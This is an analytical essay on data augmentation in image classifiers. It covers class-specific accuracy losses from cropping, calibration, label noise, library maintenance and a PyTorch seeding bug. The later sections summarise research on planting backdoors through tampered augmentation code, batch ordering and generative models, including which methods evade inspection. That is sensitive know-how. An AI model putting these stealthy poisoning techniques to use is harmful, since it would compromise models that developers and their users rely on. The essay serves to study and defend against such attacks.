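Suppose a square photograph of a graduate is labelled "mortarboard", the flat academic cap. The cap is in the top fifth of the picture and the gown fills the rest. A random square crop half the picture's height can start anywhere from the top edge to the middle. It misses the cap if it starts more than a fifth of the way down, which happens 60% of the time. The crop then shows only the gown but keeps the label "mortarboard".

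If the crop's area is equally likely to be anything from 8% to 100% of the picture, about 28% of crops miss the cap. Raising the minimum to 64% makes each side of the crop at least 80% of the picture's height, so every crop includes some of the cap.

If the training set also contains an equal number of photographs labelled "academic gown", and 20% of their views show a gown and no cap, then 28 in 48 of all gown-only views have the label "mortarboard". Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "mortarboard" a probability of 58% for these views. The model then misclassifies every picture of a gown alone as "mortarboard", although a person labelled all the original photographs correctly.

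Measurements in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) fit this account. In the paper's networks, strong cropping raised the share of "academic gown" pictures misclassified as "mortarboard" by 18.4 percentage points. The paper describes the opposite case, in which a crop of a picture labelled "academic gown" leaves only the cap. Such crops should make networks mistake caps for gowns, but this error was 7 points less common with the strongest crops than at its peak. The crops that removed the cap therefore seem to have mattered more.

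### Where the invariance comes from

Applying the same transforms to every class would make more sense if all classes varied in the same ways. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tested this on ImageNet. They first measured how invariant networks were, using

$$\mathrm{Inv}=\frac{b-d\big(f(x),f(t(x))\big)}{b},$$

where $d$ is the distance between a network's features for an image and for its transformed version, and $b$ is the typical distance between the features of two unrelated images. If unrelated images are 0.8 apart and a shift moves an image's features by 0.2, the score is 0.75. Full invariance scores 1.

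Training made ResNet-18 and a vision transformer more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness. Most of this increase came from the photographs themselves, which already show objects in many positions and kinds of light. Adding random crops and flips made ResNet-18 only slightly more invariant to shifts and hardly affected its invariance to scale. But training reduced invariance to rotation, probably because an object's orientation often helps to identify it.

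These results count against the simplest version of the invariance view, because accuracy rose a lot while measured invariance changed little. Random resized crops raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.49% to 70.05%, and random shifts alone raised it to 69.14%.

Bouchacourt and colleagues then looked for transforms that make two photographs of the same class more alike in a network's features. No single transform did so for all classes. The best transform for each class increased similarity by 3.4% on average, and the best transforms varied sensibly between classes. For example, rotation suited velvet and wool, which have no natural upright position. Yet training with different transforms for different classes did not significantly improve accuracy, so knowing how a class varies was not enough to design a better augmentation for it.

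They also compared five networks trained with random resized crops and five trained without them, in all 25 pairs. On average, 12.3% of classes had lower accuracy with the crops. Much of this was chance variation between runs, as only 17 of the 1,000 classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairs. Among those 17, accuracy on "cassette player" was lower in every pair, by 22 points on average, and accuracy on "maillot", a type of swimsuit, fell by 21 points.

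### Losses caused by the test labels

Bouchacourt and colleagues saw no pattern in the names of the affected classes, but Kirichenko and colleagues found one by looking at which classes the networks confused. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "maillot", whose pictures are almost impossible to tell apart. A network that starts labelling these pictures as the second class instead of the first can lose 20 points of accuracy on the first without getting any worse at recognising swimsuits.

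ImageNet's test counts only one label as correct for each image, even if the image shows several objects or fits several names. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore rescored their networks' answers with ReaL, a set of labels for which human reviewers accepted every plausible answer. For each class, they compared accuracy at the strongest crop setting with the best accuracy at any setting.

The 50 worst-affected classes lost about 5 points on average with the original labels, but only about 1 point with the new ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points. Accuracy on "barn spider" had fallen from 63% to 47% in their networks, but with the new labels it was highest at the strongest setting, so one of the most striking examples of apparent harm from cropping was due to the test labels.

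Scoring with the ReaL labels can also hide real errors. If a picture shows both a gown and a cap, ReaL accepts either answer. That is fair for a general test, but not for testing an application that has to find gowns.

Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that strong cropping made more common. They left out animals, whose labels are particularly unreliable.

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
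|---|---|---|
| Similar objects with different names | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Different objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Two names for nearly the same thing | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects that look alike in places | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Only the "sunglass" type is purely a naming problem. A close crop of a frying pan may leave out the shape that distinguishes it from a wok, and one of a towel may show only white cloth.

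### Changing the crops of the other class

Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the few classes that cropping had hurt, but accuracy on those classes fell just as it had before. They concluded that cropping most of the dataset changes the whole network, including how it classifies images from classes that are never cropped.

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel, which teaches the network to label wheels as cars. Switching off crops for the "wheel" class doesn't help, because the misleading pictures come from the "car" class. A developer should look for classes with more false positives, meaning pictures of other things that the network wrongly assigns to that class, and use milder crops for those classes.

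The test used ResNet-50. The table gives its accuracy on all classes, on the 50 classes most affected by strong crops, and on the other 950.

| Crop setting | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Minimum of 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for the classes they hurt | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
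| Milder crops for the 50 classes whose false positives rose most | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

The last setting regained 2.4 of the 5.2 points that the affected classes had lost and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. This supports the explanation based on false positives, but more than half the loss remained. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and crop strengths using the same images they used to measure the result. The new settings also have to be introduced early, since briefly retraining a finished network with them did not help.

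Turning off crops for the affected classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. This may be because the training close-ups then come only from other classes, so the network can learn that a close-up never belongs to an uncropped class.

### Smaller images and other transforms

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the crop experiment with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the clothing images of FashionMNIST. The effect of cropping again differed greatly between classes. On FashionMNIST, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when crops removed 36% of the height and width. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10%, and was close to zero when they removed 43%.

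These losses are much larger than those on ImageNet, but the crops worked differently. The ImageNet experiments drew a new crop size for each image, so some training images were still nearly complete. Angelakis and Rass cropped every training image to the same size and then enlarged it. When they removed 43% of each side, the network trained only on enlarged crops covering about a third of each picture, but was tested on whole pictures. Some of the losses probably came from this difference in scale rather than from lost label information.

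With a Swin Transformer, accuracy on coats began to fall rapidly when crops removed 30% of each side, compared with 23% for ResNet-50. The Swin Transformer's best accuracy was slightly lower, however, so a developer who chose it to tolerate heavier cropping would give up some average performance.

Other transforms have similar side effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that strong RandAugment raised the average accuracy of a small vision transformer by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. On CIFAR-100, mixup increased confusion between related classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the same problem in mixing methods generally and proposes a way to search for an augmentation that affects classes more evenly.

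### Confidence

Augmentation can also make a model's confidence misleading. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse, or the reverse.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues found that augmentation makes Bayesian neural networks underconfident, as if clean labels were partly random. These networks combine the predictions of many parameter settings, giving more weight to settings that assign the correct labels a higher probability. Suppose setting A gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 0.9 and setting B gives it 0.6. The photograph then favours A by a factor of 1.5. If augmentation adds a badly cropped view for which both settings give 0.5, training averages the logarithms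 of the probabilities over the two views, which reduces the factor to about 1.22. The network therefore learns less from each label than it should.

Mixup can also cause underconfidence when combined with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Yeming Wen and colleagues reported in 2021 that each method improved calibration on its own but that the combination could harm it. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, and both methods lower confidence. Suppose a single network is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. Mixup might lower its confidence to 81%, close to its accuracy. An ensemble of such networks might then be right 83% of the time with an average confidence of only 75%. The ensemble makes fewer mistakes, but anyone who sends its less confident answers to a human reviewer will send too many. Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by applying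 mixup only to classes on which the model was still overconfident.

### Augmentation when some labels are already wrong

All these experiments used mostly correct labels. Real datasets often contain wrong labels, and a label-preserving transform preserves those too. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, a preprint under peer review, that augmentation reduces the share of wrong labels that training can tolerate.

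They assume a convex loss that changes by at most $\sigma$ for each unit of change in its input. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable error, $\Delta_y$ the average size of the error in a wrong label and $\Delta_x$ the average distance by which the transforms move an image. Their bound allows a share $\eta$ of wrong labels of

$$\eta<\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\Delta_y}\ \text{ without augmentation, and }\ \eta<\frac{\varepsilon-\sigma\Delta_x}{\sigma\Delta_y}\ \text{ with it.}$$

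With $\varepsilon=0.4$ and $\sigma=\Delta_y=1$, the limit on the share of wrong labels is 40% without augmentation. It falls to 30% if the transforms move images by 0.1 on average, and to zero if they move them by 0.4 or more.

The bound is weak evidence of harm in practice. It gives only a guaranteed minimum, and a lower guarantee doesn't mean the actual result is worse. It also treats every change to an image as harmful, so it could not show a benefit. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change many pixel values and still leave the object clear. In addition, the loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters.

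In a more general analysis, Zheng and Teng measure the distance between the best model for the noisy labels and the best model for the correct ones, with and without augmentation. By this measure, augmentation helps if it reduces the distance and does harm if it increases it. A developer cannot calculate the distance without the correct labels, but the comparison shows that the effect depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount.

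Experiments by Pereira and colleagues from 2022, summarised by Zheng and Teng, support the same conclusion. Augmentation could improve accuracy substantially, even with 80% of labels wrong, when the errors did not depend on what the pictures showed. It helped little and sometimes did harm when the errors did depend on content, as when annotators confuse two similar breeds of dog.

The regularisation view can explain this difference. A network can fit arbitrary errors only by memorising individual pictures, which augmentation makes harder. But errors that follow visible features form a pattern, and augmentation gives the network more examples of that pattern.

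Zheng and Teng find the result at 80% noise surprising because they expect learning to succeed only when fewer than half the labels are wrong. That limit applies when there are two classes. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, 20% of a class's pictures have the correct label and each wrong label appears on about 9%, so the correct label is still the most common.

### What to test besides average accuracy

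The remedy depends on the cause. If crops leave a picture of one object with the label of another, as with cars and wheels, the training labels are effectively wrong, and the developer should use milder crops for the class that supplies those pictures. If the object is still visible but the crop or colour change has removed the details that distinguish it, as with frying pans and woks, the transform should be weakened or left out. Self-supervised models that had learned to ignore colour, blur and mirroring scored lower on traffic signs, possibly for the same reason. If the loss disappears when human reviewers accept every plausible label, the loss came from the metric. Weight decay causes similar losses, which suggests that regularisation too strong for a few classes is a further cause.

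Kirichenko and colleagues recommend looking for these problems by training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false positives and false negatives for each class. Each version needs several training runs, because single runs vary. Angelakis and Rass suggest starting with a few widely spaced augmentation strengths and adding intermediate ones only where accuracy changes quickly. Their version of the crop experiment needed 112 trained models instead of 1,860.

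The test set must also have enough images in each class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a measured class accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. Training more networks does not reduce the part of this error that comes from the small number of images. With 1,000 classes, some will appear to lose 10 points by chance. The developer should therefore confirm the largest losses on new images and have people check those images for ambiguous labels.

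*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes, and reports that its training method reduced this widening. But the gap can also narrow because the best class got worse, so developers need the accuracy of every class as well as the gap.

Calibration should be tested separately on the complete system, including any ensemble, because two methods that each improve calibration can worsen it when combined. Other developers who build on the model should repeat the class-by-class comparison on their own task.

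## Why training pipelines trust the augmentation step

When a crop removes the object from an image, the code has done what the developer asked, and a milder setting fixes the problem. Developers also assume, with good reason, that the code does nothing they didn't ask for.

Most transforms are simple enough to check by eye. A horizontal flip reverses each row of pixels, and anyone who displays the result can see whether it worked. In ordinary image classification, the program gives the transform only the image, so a faulty crop or colour change cannot alter the label. Mixup and CutMix are exceptions because they have to change both the image and the label.

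Augmentation also has a long record of raising accuracy, from the distorted digits of LeCun et al. to current training recipes. A developer who uses a popular open-source library can hope one of its many other users will find any mistake first. A transform that ruins the training images should also lower accuracy on held-out images, as flips did with handwritten digits.

### Where the code comes from

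Few developers need to write their own transforms. Torchvision, the PyTorch project's image library, supplies the standard ones, and Albumentations, an independent library, offers more than 70. A typical Albumentations pipeline is about five lines of code that list a random crop, a flip and a brightness change with their settings. The code that changes the pixels is inside the installed package.

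Many projects copy a whole training recipe, such as one of the configurations in timm. Others download a generative model to make extra training images. The model comes as a file of parameters that nobody can read like code, so developers can judge it only by the images it produces.

A widely used library can depend on very few people. Ecosyste.ms' *albumentations*, a statistics page in an index of open-source software, lists 170 contributors to Albumentations, but one of them, Vladimir Iglovikov, made 493 of the recorded changes under his main account, and the next most active made 133. In a July newsletter from Albumentations (2025), Iglovikov wrote that he had been the "primary (and mostly only)" maintainer for the past year and that sponsorship covered 2.5% of his living expenses. He had stopped maintaining the original library and moved all development to a successor, AlbumentationsX.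 Companies can buy a licence for it or use it under terms that may oblige them to publish their own source code.

Around April 2026, the original package still had about 4.75 million downloads a month. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so it probably has far fewer users. But Ecosyste.ms also counts about 5,500 public code repositories that depend on the library, possibly with some duplicates. In his own audit of satellite imaging, which the Albumentations blog summarises, Iglovikov found 44 public repositories that import it, from 19 organisations including NASA, IBM and Microsoft.

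Direct evidence of how closely users inspect this code is hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests they don't inspect it much. The random resized crops in PyTorch and TensorFlow differed for years before Chou compared them. Iglovikov had little idea how people used his library. In Albumentations' *Release 2.0.9*, he writes that he nearly withdrew several transforms that seemed unused, then discovered they were essential in fields such as medical imaging. To learn more, he made AlbumentationsX send the names and settings of transforms, but not images, to an analytics service by default. Users can turn this reporting off.

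Nobody could look at all the output. A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 produces 10 million views, and looking at them at one per second would take 116 days. Looking at a sample would expose a broken flip, but if a fault affected one view in 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have only a 1% chance of including an example. Albumentations can record the transforms it applies to each image, but only if the developer switches this on, and its documentation includes a warning that a replay can reproduce a bad augmentation exactly.

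### Augmentation as a defence against poisoning

Augmentation can also protect a model when someone has tampered with the stored images. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested this in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) by planting a backdoor in ResNet-18. They added a 4 × 4 pixel patch to CIFAR-10 training images from one class, without changing the labels. After training, they added the same patch to images from another class and counted how often the network assigned them to the first class.

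When every training image in the class had the patch, the attack succeeded 100% of the time without mixing, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix. When only a tenth of the images had it, the figures were 57%, 42% and 23%.

CutMix works better here because it can remove the patch while leaving part of the object. Suppose every truck picture has the patch near its centre, and the program combines a truck with a deer at $\lambda=0.6$. With mixup, the patch appears at 60% strength and the label is 0.6 truck, so the patch's strength still predicts the label exactly and the network can ignore the truck. With CutMix, the program pastes a box of about 20 × 20 pixels from the deer picture over the truck picture. The box misses the patch about 48% of the time, covers it completely 28% of the time and partly covers it otherwise. The label is 0.6 truck in every case, so the network has to recognise trucks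 by their other features too.

A random crop has the same effect when it leaves the patch out. A crop that keeps 8% of an ImageNet picture will usually miss a small patch. The standard CIFAR-10 crop shifts the picture by at most 4 pixels, so it can completely remove a patch of this size only if the patch touches the edge.

With the patch on every image in the class, CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. The undefended network had probably almost stopped recognising that class without the patch, since failing completely to recognise one of ten classes would lower accuracy by about 9 points. An ordinary accuracy test could have exposed such a heavy attack. With the patch on a tenth of the images, clean accuracy was 94% without mixing and 95% with either mixing method. Few developers would investigate a 1-point difference, yet the backdoor worked more than half the time.

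Borgnia and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack meant to make the network misclassify one particular picture. The attacker alters 1% of the training images, changing each colour value by at most 16 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The attacker chooses the changes so that training on these images moves the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the target picture with the wrong label.

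Borgnia and colleagues describe the result as a "gerrymandered" network, which puts the target in a small pocket of the wrong class among pictures that the network classifies correctly. Mixup should make such pockets harder to create, because it penalises the network when its output doesn't change linearly between training examples.

The table shows the attack's success rate. In the adapted version, the attacker knows which augmentation the developer uses and uses a network trained with it to design the altered images. MaxUp makes several views of each image, here with Cutout, and trains on the one with the highest loss. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of single examples.

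| Training | Basic attack | Adapted attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| With Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| With CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| With mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| With mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| With MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Augmentation gave a better compromise than DP-SGD, but the claim of protection "without an accuracy tradeoff" is too strong. Cutout, CutMix and ordinary mixup lowered accuracy by only about half a point, but an attacker who prepared for them still succeeded in 60% to 81% of attempts. MaxUp gave much better protection but lowered accuracy by 6 points. With 20 runs per setting, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so CutMix's apparent advantage over mixup against the adapted attack could be due to chance.

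*DP-InstaHide* (2021) extended the idea with augmentations based on differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one example can affect the result, to make the protection provable. The adapted attacks show that poisoning can survive ordinary augmentation if the attacker plans for it. These experiments used small images and attacks from 2020 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well augmentation would withstand newer attacks. The defence also assumes that the attacker altered the images before augmentation, but tampered augmentation code could add a trigger after the mixing.

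### The duplicated random numbers

A fault that Tanel Pärnamaa publicised in 2021 tests the belief that users would notice a mistake. To load images quickly, PyTorch runs several worker processes in parallel. On Linux, it normally starts each worker as a copy of the main program, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Generators that start in the same state produce the same sequence of numbers. In the demonstration that PyCoder's Weekly carried, every process returned identical random numbers.

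PyTorch already gave its own generator a different seed, or starting value, in each worker, so the fault affected only transforms that drew random numbers from NumPy, which many developers used in their own code. According to *the quest for prng*, a blog post written in reply, Pärnamaa analysed thousands of public repositories with custom datasets and reported that the vast majority had the problem. He also found it in PyTorch's official tutorial and in code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The exact share is uncertain because the count comes from one person's analysis, but the fault was clearly common.

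PyTorch's documentation warned that workers might receive duplicate NumPy seeds and return identical random numbers, according to a passage a user quotes in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*. In May 2020, a maintainer of the medical imaging library MONAI called this a known issue in reply to a bug report, which Lightrun reproduces along with the reply. *The quest for prng* argues that the behaviour is a feature, not a bug. That is defensible because the behaviour was documented, but developers who wrote random crops evidently did not expect the workers to repeat one another's crops.

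### Why held-out accuracy did not reveal it

In a typical training run, the fault probably did little damage. With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and four workers, each worker loads about 12,500 images per epoch. The workers all make the same random draws, so the program uses about 12,500 different draws four times each instead of making 50,000. The next epoch repeats these draws if PyTorch starts new workers from an unchanged NumPy state, as it does by default.

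But PyTorch also shuffles the images, using its own generator, so a given picture usually gets a different draw in each epoch. The standard crops and flips allow only 162 views, and 12,500 draws include each about 77 times. Over the whole run, every picture therefore appears in about as many views as it would without the fault. The fault might do little harm with richer augmentation either, since Mintun and colleagues found that about 1,000 fixed AugMix transforms worked as well as an unlimited supply.

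The damage could be much greater if the developer turned shuffling off. Each picture would then get the same augmentation in every epoch, and flips and crops fixed in that way added nothing in the experiments of Geiping and colleagues. The program would still finish normally and report a plausible accuracy. To see the damage, the developer would need a second run with correct seeds, and nobody makes that comparison without already suspecting a fault. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in *the quest for prng*, commented that bugs in deep learning "silently make results slightly worse".

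Ordinary validation also never runs the augmentation code, so it can detect only faults that noticeably change the model's answers on the test images.

### The fix and its limits

PyTorch's developers fixed the fault by giving NumPy a separate seed in each worker by default. That seed had to differ from the one used by Python's built-in generator, because the two generators use the same algorithm and would have produced the same sequence from the same seed. PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* dealt with this, and gives as one reason for the change that most users were unaware of the problem. The function it added is still in PyTorch 2.6, as Debian's *worker.py* shows.

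This default applies only to NumPy's shared generator. Albumentations gives each pipeline its own generators and must seed them itself, which is probably why the same fault appeared there years later. Several PyTorch workers had started with identical seeds, so the library had not randomised their transforms properly. Albumentations lists the fix as critical in release 2.0.9, the first version of AlbumentationsX. Current versions combine the pipeline's seed with a different number from PyTorch for each worker.

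The original package stopped at version 2.0.8, and its maintainer has said he will not fix even critical bugs, so anyone who still installs it presumably gets the version with the fault.

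## Why the augmentation step is a privileged place to alter training

The duplicated random numbers were an accident and probably reduced accuracy only slightly. Someone who deliberately tampered with augmentation code could plant a backdoor, and developers would have just as little reason to look at the altered images.

Most research on backdoors in image models studies attacks on the dataset rather than on the augmentation step. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes dataset poisoning as the most intensively studied method, and treats cleaning the data before training as a basic defence. Augmentation code runs after that cleaning.

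### What the augmentation code can reach

Somebody who poisons a dataset usually controls only a small part of it. If an attacker alters 1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the 500 altered files stay on disk, where anyone can examine them before or after training. Augmentation code processes every image in every epoch, which makes 10 million views in a run of 200 epochs. If tampered code altered a random 1% of those views, it would produce 100,000 altered views, and about 87% of the images would appear in altered form at least once, without any change to the files on disk.

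Augmentation code also changes pixels at random as part of its normal operation. Comparing a stored photograph with its original copy can reveal tampering. But views normally differ from the original, and they also differ between untampered training runs that use different random numbers, so the developer has nothing to compare a view with unless they have recorded every random draw.

Transforms other than mixing methods can also access the labels. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, point out that developers often build augmentation into the object that supplies the dataset. Code there can handle an image together with its label and keep information from one image to the next. Otherwise, Rance and colleagues assume an attacker with little access, who handles individual training examples and cannot observe the model.

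An attack on the augmentation step leaves little evidence. The program normally doesn't keep the augmented views, so anyone who inspects the stored dataset, even after the attack, finds the original images with their original labels. The developer releases the trained parameters, usually without the augmentation code. The backdoor is already in those parameters, so deleting the code or installing a clean version doesn't remove it. Someone who investigates a faulty model months later may find only a clean dataset and a clean current release of the library.

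### Why correct labels do not protect the model

A developer who saved a sample of views could find any false labels among them. But the way training works does not guarantee that a model is safe, even if every view is a valid picture of its class and has the correct label.

Training changes the parameters only through gradients. For a batch of $B$ views, the update is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta_k,t_i(x_i),y_i\big),$$

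where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The images and labels affect the result only through the average gradient. Two batches with the same average gradient change the parameters in exactly the same way, whatever the pictures show.

Suppose a model has two weights, and a mislabelled picture containing a trigger would produce the gradient (2, −1). Two ordinary views with correct labels produce the gradients (3, 1) and (1, −3), which average to (2, −1). A batch of these two views therefore trains the model exactly as the mislabelled picture would.

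Random selection normally keeps such coincidences from adding up. Suppose that, for one weight, a photograph gives a gradient of 1 and its mirror image gives −1, and that these values stay constant. With a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred random draws typically move the weight by about 0.1, because most of the steps cancel out. If the code picks the mirror image every time, the weight moves by 1. In both cases, every view is valid and correctly labelled. Augmented training optimises the developer's objective only if the code draws views at random from the chosen distribution $Q$, and the training loop doesn't check this.

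### Attacks through the selection and order of images

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on one random batch after another. The researchers tampered only with how the program forms and orders batches, leaving every image and label unaltered.

Order matters because each step starts where the previous one ended. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two batches at the starting parameters, and let $H_2$ be the matrix that describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the parameters move. After both steps, the parameters are approximately

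$$\theta_3\approx\theta_1-\eta\,(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2\,g_1.$$

Swapping the batches leaves the middle term unchanged but turns the last one into $\eta^2H_1g_2$. For example, take a single weight that starts at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and two batches with losses of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. The first batch pulls the weight towards 1 and the second towards −1. The weight ends at −0.01 in this order and at 0.01 in the reverse order, so the later batch has slightly more influence. An attacker who controls the order of thousands of batches can make many of these small differences add up in the same direction.

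Reordering whole batches lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but it made almost no difference on a set of news articles with the same batch size. When the attacker moved images between batches instead, the network's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 26% to 31%, reached in the first epoch while the attacker was still just collecting data. After that, its answers were close to random guesses. In another test, a single epoch of interference held training back for more than 90 epochs.

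Sabotage on this scale would alert any developer. A backdoor is more worrying because the model keeps working. Reordering did not give Shumailov and colleagues enough freedom to plant one, so they chose which clean images went into a batch, with repeats and omissions allowed, to make the batch's gradient resemble that of a batch containing the trigger and false labels.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, an older convolutional network. At best, the trigger worked on 91% of test images when the attacker could calculate the network's own loss, and on 68% when the attacker had no access to the network and trained a substitute on the same data. In both results, accuracy on ordinary test images stayed within about 1 percentage point of normal training. With ordinary poisoning, which alters images and labels, the trigger worked on over 99% of test images.

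The success rates of 91% and 68% varied with the class the attacker wanted the model to choose, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points. A second trigger succeeded only 22% to 34% of the time with access to the network and 16% to 18% without it, compared with about 10% by chance. Both triggers were conspicuous. Shumailov and colleagues found that the method controls a model's answers mainly on pictures far from its training data. A photograph with a large artificial mark is far from that data, so ordinary examples do little to correct the model's answer to it. This would also explain why accuracy on pictures without a trigger hardly fell.

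The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. Shumailov and colleagues argue that clean images can approximate any tampered update if the covariance matrix of their gradients is non-singular, meaning that the gradients vary in every direction. But the gradients of 50,000 images span at most 50,000 directions, and a modern network has millions of parameters, so a finite dataset normally fails this condition and an exact match is usually impossible. The evidence that a rough match can be good enough comes only from the experiments.

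Code for these attacks could also sit in the operating system, the storage system or the software that loads data in advance. Shumailov and colleagues add that different organisations may control these components when a model is large. A component that only selects images is limited to the stored images, whereas augmentation code can choose among many views of each one, which gives an attacker more gradients to combine.

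### Three backdoors planted through augmentation

Rance and colleagues tested three ways that augmentation code alone might plant a backdoor in a model trained on a clean dataset. In the first, the code changed labels. In the second, a generative model produced new images and the labels stayed the same. In the third, the code only chose among views that the normal augmentation could have produced. For the generative method, the table shows the result with the highest clean accuracy on each dataset. Omniglot is a dataset of handwritten characters, reduced here to 50 classes with 15 training images each.

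| What the code did | Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 92.5–94.7% | 98.7–100% |
| Changed labels | CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 75.0–77.5% | 91.9–100% |
| Generated images, kept labels | MNIST | 99.3% | 83.3% | 99.7% |
| Generated images, kept labels | Omniglot | 84.1% | 53.1% | 73.3% |
| Chose among normal views | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 95.8% |

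Changing labels was the most effective method and reduced accuracy the least. The code used an ordinary image transform as the trigger and gave the transformed images a false label. On CIFAR-10, five of the six versions changed clean accuracy by less than 0.4 points, which is too little for a developer to notice. Rance and colleagues expect later transforms to remove such a trigger less easily than CutMix can remove a small patch, but they did not test this.

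The false labels are this method's weakness, since a person could find them by comparing the augmented images with their labels. They are harder to find when the tampered transform is a version of CutMix, because standard CutMix changes labels too. An attacker also has less control over a trigger that can occur by chance. If a camera produces the same effect as the transform, the model will make strange mistakes in ordinary use, and somebody may investigate.

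The tampering is harder to detect in the generative case because the malicious behaviour is in the generator's parameters, so reading the code would not reveal it. But the loss of accuracy was severe. On MNIST, the best version misclassified about one digit in six, compared with fewer than one in 100 without the attack. On Omniglot, the trigger worked every time in one version, but that version classified only 26% of ordinary characters correctly.

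Rance and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard for this type of generator, which had to recognise the class of an image as well as produce a new one. Part of the loss in accuracy may have been unrelated to the backdoor. The MNIST accuracy without an attack is identical to the figure in the label-changing experiment, which used no generator, so the same generator without a backdoor might also have lowered accuracy. The attack is technically clean-label because it leaves the labels unchanged, but it could turn a picture of a 1 into a 0 with a trigger while the label stayed "1". Anyone who looked at those images would see that something was wrong.

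The last case matters most for the argument about gradients, because inspecting individual views would not reveal the attack. AugMix could have produced every view by chance, and every label was correct. The code chose combinations of views whose gradient resembled that of a tampered batch. It trained a substitute network to estimate the gradients, as the attacker without access did in the ordering experiments.

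Trigger success rose with batch size, from 84.7% to 95.8%, probably because a larger batch gives the attacker more views to adjust. Rance and colleagues compare their best result with the 91% from the ordering attack, in which the attacker had access to the network. The 68% achieved without access is a closer comparison, though the two experiments used different networks. The substitute in the AugMix experiment also had the same design as the network under attack, whereas an attacker who publishes a library would not normally know which design each user trains.

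Clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points at the largest batch size and by more than 4 points at the others. A developer would probably notice this if they had trained the same model before, but might not if they were training it for the first time. Rance and colleagues acknowledge the loss. They also acknowledge that searching for suitable views takes noticeable time and that a careful reading of the source code could expose the attack.

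The experiment also provides little evidence about full-scale training. The network trained only briefly before the attack, which is why its accuracy without an attack was 83.8%, about 10 points below the figure in the label-changing experiment on the same dataset. The tampered batches came at the end of training, so the results do not show whether the backdoor would survive further normal training. All three cases used small images, and the largest dataset had 60,000 training pictures. They do not show that choosing among valid views would work on ImageNet or in a model the size of DINOv3.

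### Image generators as suppliers of tampered images

Later research has concentrated on generative augmentation, where the early generator's weaknesses mattered most. Diffusion models produce far better images, and developers often download one that someone else trained. Lapid and Dubin (*Losing Control*, 2025) counted more than 1,100 versions of ControlNet, an add-on that steers a diffusion model, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They write that anyone can upload such a model with little or no verification. They also poisoned an add-on so that a trigger in its input made it produce offensive images, but the attack targeted the generator's own output, not classifiers trained on it.

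Many earlier attacks on diffusion models would be of little use against augmentation. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that the attacker usually had to control the random noise from which the model starts. Such control is unrealistic when the model runs on the victim's computer. To tamper with training images, a generator has to add the trigger by itself while the user makes ordinary requests.

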